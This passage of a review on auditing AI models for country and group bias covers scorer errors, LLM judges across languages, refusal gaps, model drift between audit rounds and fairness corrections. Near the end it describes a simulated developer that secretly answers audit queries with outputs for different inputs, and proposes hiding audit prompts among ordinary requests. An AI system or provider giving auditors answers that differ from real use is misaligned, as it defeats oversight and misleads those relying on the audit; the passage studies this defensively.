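The first column does not support the conclusion in *Are LLMs Ready for Conflict Monitoring?* that the models, even the two specially trained ones, are severely biased in favour of state forces. AfroConfliBERT misclassified only 28 of the 1,000 Nigerian events. With 500 events in each group, 28 errors can shift the gap by at most 5.6 points, so the gap in ACLED's own labels must be at least 25 points. A model that gave the label equally often to both groups would have to miss many real attacks or label many other events as attacks.

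AfroConfliBERT, Mistral and Llama have similar gaps in the first column, but the error columns show that they make different mistakes. Mistral often missed attacks on civilians by state forces. Llama recognised attacks by state forces and non-state groups equally well, but it raised more false alarms about non-state groups. AfroConfliBERT had no significant gap in either kind of error.

Error rates can also differ between groups when the gap in labels is small. In Cameroon, AfroConfliBERT applied the label to state forces only 5.8 points less often, but its false alarm rate was 8.4 points higher for them, a highly significant difference.

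Some errors would distort comparisons between countries. Gemma labelled 18.3% of Cameroon's battles between armed groups as violence against civilians (95% confidence interval 14.6% to 22.7%). It labelled none of the 362 real attacks on civilians as battles (interval 0% to 1.0%). An auditor who used Gemma to measure the danger to civilians would overstate that danger most in countries where most of the violence is between armed groups.

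ACLED is also an imperfect baseline. The study cites earlier research that found geographic bias in which events get reported, and no classifier can identify an attack that nobody reported. The two specially trained models also learned from ACLED's labels, so their close agreement with them partly shows that they learned ACLED's conventions.

### Cases at the European Court of Human Rights

Human rights judgments provide a different kind of record. In *HALF*, Mekky, El Herraoui and colleagues (2025) tested eight models in nine areas of use, including law. In the legal task, the models read cases from the European Court of Human Rights and predicted which articles of the European Convention on Human Rights the state had violated. The researchers measured accuracy with F1 scores, on a scale from 0 to 100, and compared it by defendant state and by the applicant's gender and age.

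The largest disparity in the task was 10.6 points, between defendant states for OpenAI's o4-mini. The defendant state produced the largest gap for five of the eight models, but the applicant's age produced a larger one for DeepSeek V3, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini. These results are more mixed than Mekky and colleagues' statement that the defendant state produced the largest gaps in general.

The 10.6 points also understate the difference between the best and worst groups, because the measure is a standard deviation. The task comes from an earlier benchmark, FairLex, which sorts the states into Central and Eastern Europe and the rest. For o4-mini, the two groups averaged 52.6 and the worse group scored 42.0, so the better group must have scored about 63, a gap of about 21 points. With only two regional groups, the test cannot show how the models treat any particular country.

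The cases also differ between regions, unlike the texts in a swap experiment. One region's cases may involve rarer articles or more complicated facts, which would lower a model's accuracy even if the state's name had no effect on its output.

A small accuracy gap between groups can result from poor accuracy for all of them. The three small Llama models had disparities of at most 2.5 points between defendant states, but their average F1 scores were only 12 to 25, which left little room for a gap. HALF nevertheless gives them fairness scores of 0.75 to 0.78 for this task, compared with 0.21 for o4-mini.

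### When the scorer misses more in one country

The scorer's accuracy may also vary by country. Suppose 10% of the outputs about Country A are harmful and 20% of those about Country B. The scorer flags no harmless outputs, but it flags 90% of the harmful outputs about A and only 45% of those about B. It would then report a 9% rate of harmful outputs for both countries.

| | Country A | Country B |
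|---|---|---|
| Outputs | 200 | 200 |
| Harmful outputs | 20 | 40 |
| Harmful outputs that the scorer flags | 18 | 18 |
| Flag rate | 9% | 9% |
| Harmful outputs that the scorer misses | 2 | 22 |

The audit reports no gap, although the model produces harmful outputs twice as often for Country B.

In general, if the true rate is *t*, the scorer catches a share *c* of the harmful outputs and it wrongly flags a share *f* of the harmless ones, then:

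flag rate = *c* × *t* + *f* × (1 − *t*)

False alarms can create a gap where none exists. If 10% of the outputs about each country are harmful and the scorer catches them all, but also flags 5% of the harmless outputs about Country B and none about Country A, the flag rates are 10% for Country A and 14.5% for Country B.

Moderate differences in the catch rate between countries could overturn the result of the ten-country audit, where the flag rates run from 8% to 12%. Suppose there are no false alarms and every country's catch rate is between 60% and 90%. If the catch rate is 60% for the country with the lowest flag rate and 90% for the one with the highest, both countries have a true rate of 13.3%. If the catch rates are reversed, the true rates are 8.9% and 20%, and the real gap is about 11 points instead of the measured 4.

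Loaded wording may cause some of these differences. In the conflict study, adding the word "unprovoked" to event descriptions changed 21.1% of the labels for Nigeria and 16.7% for Cameroon, while neutral edits changed 4.4% and 12.2%. Only the Nigerian effect was statistically significant, and the study concludes that the models react differently to wording in the two countries. But the rates for "unprovoked" are close, and most of the contrast comes from the neutral edits. The results more strongly support the conclusion that a few loaded words can change a label, so a scorer may make more errors about countries whose news coverage uses more of them.

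### Language and the judge's verdict

Country audits often compare outputs in different languages, and language can affect a scorer's accuracy. Yin (2026), in *Does the Judge Prefer English?*, took 419 pairs of answers in which one was known to follow its instructions better, and used a language model to translate each pair into Chinese and into a mixture of Chinese and English. Four models then judged which answer in each pair was better, seeing every pair in both orders.

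Switching from English to Chinese changed between 11.1% and 14.4% of the verdicts, depending on the judge. For the mixture, the range was 10.7% to 12.9%. All four judges were most accurate in English. In Chinese, their accuracy fell by between 2.7 points (DeepSeek V4 Flash, from 90.5% to 87.8%) and 6.0 points (GPT-4.1 Mini, from 78.8% to 72.8%).

Yin did not measure the judges' instability floor, so some of the flips may be noise, even though the judges ran at temperature zero. Noise cannot easily explain the loss of accuracy, which was statistically significant in every comparison. Translation errors might explain part of it, since no bilingual reader checked the translations. But when Yin excluded 19 items that an automatic check had marked as suspicious, the flip rates stayed between 9.1% and 13.8%.

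When the judges compared an English answer with its own Chinese translation, they called a tie in 82% to 98% of cases, and in the rest they picked the Chinese version more often than the English one. An auditor who tested only for a preference between languages could therefore miss that the judges make more mistakes in one of them.

These results mean that an auditor who scores each country's outputs in its own language should not assume that the scorer is equally accurate in all of them. They do not show that the judges treat countries differently, because Yin did not vary the country in any item and language is only a rough guide to country. The loss of accuracy also does not show whether a scorer would flag too many Chinese outputs as harmful or too few, because the judges were picking the better of two answers, not deciding whether one answer was harmful.

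### Outputs that never get a score

Missing outputs can distort a comparison even if the scorer makes no mistakes. In *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, DeepSeek-R1:7b refused 46% of the questions with Indian names and 87% of those with Japanese names. It was right on between 51% and 57% of the questions it answered, depending on the nationality of the names.

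The model's accuracy on these yes-or-no questions was close to 50% for every group, about what guessing would give. Guessing would also produce similar accuracy across groups, so the similarity doesn't show that the model treated the names alike. An auditor who looked only at the answers would miss the 41-point difference in refusals, which matters more to someone who needs an answer.

The cause of the refusals is less clear. The researchers turned off the model's step-by-step reasoning and counted any reply that did not start with yes or no as uncertain, so some of the "refusals" may be replies in the wrong format. The refusal rate also ranged from 46% to 72% depending on the activity in the question, such as a party or a meeting, so names were not the only cause.

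With so many answers missing, equal flag rates would be almost no evidence that the groups are equal. If the scorer flags 10% of the answers in both groups, the rate over all the questions could be from about 5% to 51% with 46% of the answers missing, and from about 1% to 88% with 87% missing.

Refusals can also make a model's answers look biased. In one of HALF's mental health tasks, Llama 3B's score fell by 35 points when the prompt said the person was a minor. Mekky and colleagues traced the fall mostly to refusals, which the scoring counted as failures. The model did treat minors differently, but mostly by refusing to answer, which needs a different fix from poor judgment.

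### Labels, error rates and calibration

The most useful check on a scorer is a set of human labels for each country. The labellers should know the country and its language and should not see the scorer's verdict. At least two people should label each output, because if they disagree more often about one country than another, the human labels for that country are also less reliable.

The sample has to include outputs that the scorer did not flag. In the example with 9% flag rates, every flagged output is harmful in both countries, so an auditor who rechecked only the flags would find no errors. Labelling 50 unflagged outputs per country would reveal about six harmful ones for Country B and none or one for Country A.

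With these labels, the auditor can report the catch rate and the false-alarm rate for each country and use the formula above to correct the flag rates. The accuracy of the correction depends on how accurately those two rates are estimated. If the auditor labels all 200 outputs about a country and finds 20 harmful ones, 18 of which the scorer caught, the 95% confidence interval for the catch rate runs from about 68% to 99%. To narrow the interval to about 5 percentage points on either side, the auditor would need about 140 harmful outputs, which means labelling 1,400 outputs if 10% are harmful. The auditor could instead write 140 harmful outputs for each country and count how many the scorer catches. This takes less work, but invented examples may be easier to recognise than real ones.

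When the scorer produces probabilities instead of flags, the auditor should also check calibration by country. The usual method sorts the scores into bins and compares the average score in each bin with the share of cases that had the outcome. Small countries tend to look worse on this measure, even when the scores are perfectly calibrated, because they have less data. If the true risk in a bin is 20% and the bin holds 20 cases, the observed share will typically be off by about 9 points through chance alone, compared with about 0.9 points if the bin holds 2,000 cases.

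Petersen and colleagues reduce this problem by subtracting an estimate of the chance error. They also use as many bins as they can while keeping at least ten cases in each and making sure the observed risk still rises from one bin to the next. In their simulations, this approach gave more reliable results than the standard measures. They recommend reporting each group's result with its own confidence interval, so that readers can see which comparisons the data support.

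Even a better measure cannot make up for a very small sample. Petersen and colleagues tried theirs on 4,652 records of young offenders in Catalonia, where the groups they compared had as few as 100 people in the test data. The results were so uncertain that they showed almost nothing about whether the model was fair to the smaller groups. The researchers then used a national health register to predict depression, with at least 2,000 people in each group, and found clear differences. In the group where the model did best, it gave a person with depression a higher risk score than a person without it about 75% of the time, compared with only 60% in the group where it did worst. The ten-country audit has 200 outputs per country, so its groups are much closer in size to those in the first study than to those in the second.

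## Observation of systems in use: change over time, real cases and what people object to

Even with an accurate scorer and thousands of outputs per country, an auditor learns only how the tested model version responds to the tested prompts. People send a model their own requests, often through a product that adds instructions and filters, and the provider can later change the model, instructions or filters. To find out how the product treats different countries, someone has to observe it on real inputs and do so repeatedly over time.

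### The same audit three times in thirteen months

*Auditing a Moving Target* reports the results of the same audit run in September 2025, September 2026 and October 2026. Models from five providers played a venture capital investor. Each prompt contained a startup pitch and the founder's name and university, and the model decided whether to invest and how many euros to give.

The 36 names signalled the founder's gender and one of six origins (white American, French, Han Chinese, Latinx, Kurdish or Roma). Three of the six universities were elite, such as Harvard, and three were less prestigious ones in the same countries, such as the University of Utah. Pairing each name with each university gave 216 founder profiles. At 25 calls per profile, each model received 5,400 calls per pitch, and the whole study took 248,400.

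The clearest bias was a preference for founders from elite universities, who received more money on average in all sixteen runs of the main pitch. In October 2026, six models judged six pitches each, and the preference was statistically significant in 33 of the 36 combinations. The study uses this preference as a test case, without calling it unfair, because the effect is large and appears in every model.

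A year after the 2025 audit, each of the four models had either become unavailable through the same service or begun to give different results.

| Model audited in September 2025 | What happened next |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | The hosting company Together AI withdrew it from the service used for the audit on 14 May 2026 |
| Mistral Large 2411 | Mistral retired it on 31 May 2026 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Google shut it down on 1 June 2026 |
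| GPT-4.1 | Still available under the same name, but with different results; OpenAI plans to shut it down on 14 January 2027 |

DeepSeek-V3.1 and Mistral Large 2411 have public weights, so an auditor could still run them elsewhere. Gemini 2.0 Flash is out of reach.

The next table shows how some of the effects changed for GPT-4.1. Each number is the difference in the amount invested, in standard deviations, compared with white American names in the rows for names and with American universities in the last two rows.

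| Effect | September 2025 | September 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elite university | +0.47 | +0.37 | +0.38 |
| French name | +0.30 | 0.00 | +0.07 |
| Han Chinese name | +0.10 | −0.05 | −0.07 |
| Kurdish name | +0.16 | +0.05 | +0.11 |
| Chinese university | −0.24 | −0.10 | −0.03 |
| British university | −0.14 | −0.03 | −0.05 |

The prompts were identical character for character, but the nine effects the study tracked changed more between the two Septembers than chance would explain (p = 0.005). It is less certain which effects changed. If every call counts as an independent observation, the advantage for French names clearly disappeared. But each origin had only six names, and when the analysis accounted for differences between names, no single change remained significant after correction.

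The cause is also unclear. OpenAI says that it changes its infrastructure a few times a year and that this can alter a model's output. But the 2025 run did not record which model answered, so OpenAI may instead have replaced the model.

The newer models also preferred elite founders, but sometimes in a different way. DeepSeek's old model funded them 7 percentage points more often than other founders and gave those it funded about €30,000 more. Its successor funded them 33 points more often but gave them only about €9,400 more. An auditor who looked only at the amounts given to funded founders would report that the bias had fallen by more than two thirds.

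For Mistral, the effect rose from 0.23 to 0.51 standard deviations, although the gap in euros did not grow. The new model's amounts varied much less, so the same gap was larger when measured in standard deviations.

### When an audit result expires

*Auditing a Moving Target* argues that an audit result expires when the provider changes the model, even if the bias persists. New York City lets employers rely on a hiring audit for up to a year. The providers in the study promise at most six months' notice before retiring a model, and some promise none. OpenAI and Mistral state a notice period of six months for models like those in the study, but each gave only three months.

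On 8 October 2026, less than four weeks after the second round of the audit, Google began sending requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google announced this in its changelog, but an auditor who read only the model's replies would not have known.

The argument is stronger for the size of a bias than for its direction. The preference for elite founders found in 2025 also appeared in every model tested in 2026. The effects of a founder's origin, which are closer to what a country audit measures, were less stable. The study's theory also came after the results of the first two rounds, so those results fit the theory but did not test it.

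A finding of near-equality may go out of date faster than one of large bias. GPT-4.1's preference for elite founders shrank by 0.10 standard deviations and was still easy to see, but a shift of the same size could turn a gap of zero into a small bias against one country.

A reader of an undated fairness card cannot tell whether the results describe the model now available. A general label, such as the one in the Mistral probe, is not enough to establish this, and even a dated version name did not guarantee the same results from GPT-4.1.

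The ten-country card already has entries for the test date, the version and the prompts. The auditor should also save the version that the service reports with each reply. Running the audit twice within a few weeks would show how much the results normally vary. The auditor should then repeat it whenever the provider announces a change, and at regular intervals, because providers do not announce every change. With only 200 outputs per country, a repeat could easily miss a change of less than about 8 percentage points in one country's flag rate.

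### A child-welfare model in Latin America

Some of the most detailed evidence about systems in public use concerns predictive risk models, which calculate a score from a person's records and write no text. The numbers from this evidence do not apply to language models, but some of the same mistakes could occur in both.

*Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026) describes an audit of a system that scores 3.9 million children in an unnamed Latin American country. Officials use the scores to decide which children may need protection, and the system suggests an alert for the top 5%. The auditors delivered their report in March 2020, but the institutions that commissioned it never published it, so outsiders cannot check the findings.

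The developers deliberately left indigenous status out of the model. It still predicted higher risk for indigenous children, at a relative level of 1.0 compared with 0.78 for other children. The model used 280 other variables, and scores rose as parents' education and municipal income fell, so some of these variables may have acted as proxies for indigenous status.

A swap experiment would have missed this disparity because indigenous status was not an input, so changing it could not change any child's score. Similarly, swapping the stated nationality would not reveal a language model's penalty for a University of Lagos degree.

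The score also estimated how likely a child was to enter a protection programme that separates the child from the family, although officials thought it measured how much danger the child was in. The developers had tried five possible outcomes and chosen the one the model could predict best. Many children suffer serious harm without ever entering such a programme, because it has no room or because their cases never reach the agency.

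The gap by citizenship is hard to interpret. The model predicted high risk for citizens 1.62 times as often as for foreign children. But many migrant children have no national identification number, so the records probably miss many of them, and Galdon Clavell and Magaard consider them the group most likely to be at high risk. If a flag brings help, a low flag rate can mean that children who need help are being missed rather than favoured. An auditor of a language model should likewise ask whether a country's low risk score reflects low risk or a lack of information.

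The model's main performance figure was misleading too. Its developers reported an area under the curve of 0.94, meaning that about 94% of the time it would rank a child who was later separated above one who was not. But at the threshold for alerts, it missed 27% of the children who were later separated. About 3 children in 1,000 are separated, so if the system flags 5% of all children, only about 4% of those flagged will be separated.

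### A correction that worked against international students

After an audit finds a gap, someone may try to close it by adjusting the outputs. In *Fairness Theatre*, McConvey, Zhai and colleagues (2026) tested six such corrections on a risk model that predicts which college students will complete their programmes. Colleges often buy these systems from companies and cannot change how they work, so the researchers built their own version from the records of a public college in Ontario, Canada, and tested it on 42,138 students.

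Before any correction, the model predicted success for 91.6% of international students and 75.6% of domestic ones. Among students who did not complete their programmes, it had wrongly predicted success for 56.3% of international students and 43.8% of domestic ones. Advisers contact only the students whom the model flags, so they would not contact those wrongly predicted to succeed.

One correction changed predictions in favour of the smaller group, on the assumption that this group was at a disadvantage. International students were the smaller group, but the model already predicted success for them more often than for other students. The correction changed 706 predictions, all for international students and all from "at risk" to "successful". The share of struggling international students that the model missed rose from 56.3% to 77.3%. These rates imply that about 580 of the 706 students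 did not complete their programmes.

A different correction also used group size and made a smaller error in the same direction. When McConvey and colleagues set it to favour the group with the lower predicted success rate instead, the gap in predictions fell from 16.1 to 8.6 points, but the share of struggling domestic students it missed rose from 43.8% to 49.9%.

Another method nearly removed the gap between women and men in how often it correctly recognised successful students, but only by predicting success for almost everyone. It recognised 99.8% of successful women and 99.5% of successful men, while the share of struggling students it missed rose from 56% to 84% for women and from 41% to 73% for men. An auditor who looked only at the gap among successful students would call this an improvement.

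The researchers had to adapt some of the published methods and do not know how closely their model matches the college's own, so the exact error rates may not apply elsewhere. But anyone who adjusts a language model's flags by country could make the same mistake. The large models in *Need or Reputation?* already favoured people from the Global South when they had to choose, so a correction that assumed the opposite would have widened the gap. An auditor needs to know which errors affect each country before making a correction, and should measure those errors again afterwards.

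### Which gaps people object to

Auditors often treat the largest gap as the most important. Alexander, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents*, tested whether the public does the same. They had GPT-5.4 write scenarios about everyday decisions, such as whether to complete the census online or on paper. The model then played 20 characters from each group, choosing an action for each character. The groups differed by race, gender identity or political ideology, but not by nationality.

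The researchers kept a scenario if the groups' choices differed significantly. If they did not, the model could replace the scenario up to three times. This process produced 506 cases. Because the researchers were searching for differences, this number does not show how common such differences are.

Researchers showed 500 American adults pairs of cases from a set of 306 and asked which case in each pair more deserved a bias review. The participants made 8,010 choices. The size of the gap correlated only weakly with a case's priority (0.26 for political ideology, 0.04 for race and 0.06 for gender identity). Participants gave more weight to high-stakes decisions and to cases in which every character from a group made the same choice.

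These results do not show that people would treat a one-point gap and a 40-point gap alike. With 20 characters per group and choices evenly split overall, a gap usually had to be about 35 to 45 points to be statistically significant, so participants mostly compared large gaps with one another. When different people judged the same pair, they picked the same case only 52.9% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

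Participants sometimes accepted a gap because it matched a stereotype. In one scenario, female characters were more likely than male ones to set off an outdoor siren when a stranger came to the door. One participant objected that this made women look fearful, while another found it realistic. Similarly, someone who believes that travellers from a certain country overstay their visas might not object when a model flags those travellers more often.

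Such a survey could still show an auditor comparing countries which decisions people think matter, but it should include people from those countries and report where they disagree. Alexander and colleagues also studied characters in a simulation, not agents acting for real users, so their cases do not show what happens in a deployed product.

### Real prompts, cost and access

An outside auditor rarely has the prompts people actually send. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* points out that job applications and patient records are private, that public test sets may not resemble them, and that every query to a commercial model costs money. Employers, hospitals and civil-society groups may each hold some realistic prompts, but none has the full range.

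The study divided a set of online comments among 20 simulated auditors, who used a small Qwen model to label the comments as toxic or not. Each auditor then estimated the gap between two groups. The middle 90% of their estimates spanned 14 percentage points when all the auditors had similar comments. When the comments were very different from one auditor to the next, the range was 181 points, and many auditors found a gap in the wrong direction.

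Averaging the auditors' estimates does not solve the problem, as this invented example shows.

| Auditor | Flags for Country A | Flags for Country B | Gap (A − B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer | 9 of 90 (10%) | 3 of 10 (30%) | −20 points |
| Hospital | 5 of 10 (50%) | 27 of 90 (30%) | +20 points |
| Both, with counts added | 14 of 100 (14%) | 30 of 100 (30%) | −16 points |

The average of the two gaps is zero, but the model flags Country B more than twice as often across all the prompts. The auditors can calculate this overall gap by sharing only their counts, which keeps their prompts private. The result describes real use only if the combined prompts represent real use. It also does not show that the country's name caused the gap, because the two auditors' prompts differ in other ways.

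Sharing counts also lets a dishonest auditor submit false ones. In one simulation, the true gap was about 23 points, but two dishonest auditors alongside 20 honest ones made the model look fair. A proposed defence gives less weight to auditors whose reports are inconsistent with their earlier ones. With this defence, clearly unfair models never passed, even when 49% of the auditors were dishonest. Audits of models with small gaps were the hardest to protect, because a slight shift in the estimate can change the verdict.

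Many systems never get an outside audit. Galdon Clavell and Magaard count fewer than twenty published independent audits and assessments across the Global South in a decade, while researchers have documented 234 public-sector algorithms in Latin America alone. Galdon Clavell and Magaard blame a lack of funding and of legal requirements more than the cost of the work, since their own audits were small. As a result, little outside evidence exists about how systems perform in many of the countries to which models tend to give lower scores.

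Auditors and companies also disagree about access to a model's internals. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, tested how much such access helps. They built 1,650 small classifiers with known gaps between two groups and trained other networks to estimate those gaps from 4 to 100 queries. More queries reduced the average error by 4 to 10 percentage points, except with the smallest estimating networks. Larger estimating networks reduced the error by 2 to 10 points, and access to the classifiers' internals reduced it by only 1 to 3.

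This makes sense because an auditor can measure average outputs from outside the model. The classifiers used only five input features, so the exact numbers would be different for a language model. But an auditor estimating a gap between countries would probably gain more from using more and better prompts than from examining the model's internals.

Access mattered much more when the answers might be false. In another experiment, Goyal and colleagues simulated a developer who sometimes returned the classifier's answer to a different input. The auditor's network detected this no better than guessing when it had only the answers. With full access to the classifier's internals, it scored about 0.7 on average, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

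An outside auditor can estimate a gap between groups without special access, but only if the provider answers audit prompts the same way it answers other customers' prompts. Sending the audit prompts through ordinary customer accounts, mixed with normal requests, would make it harder for the provider to treat them differently.
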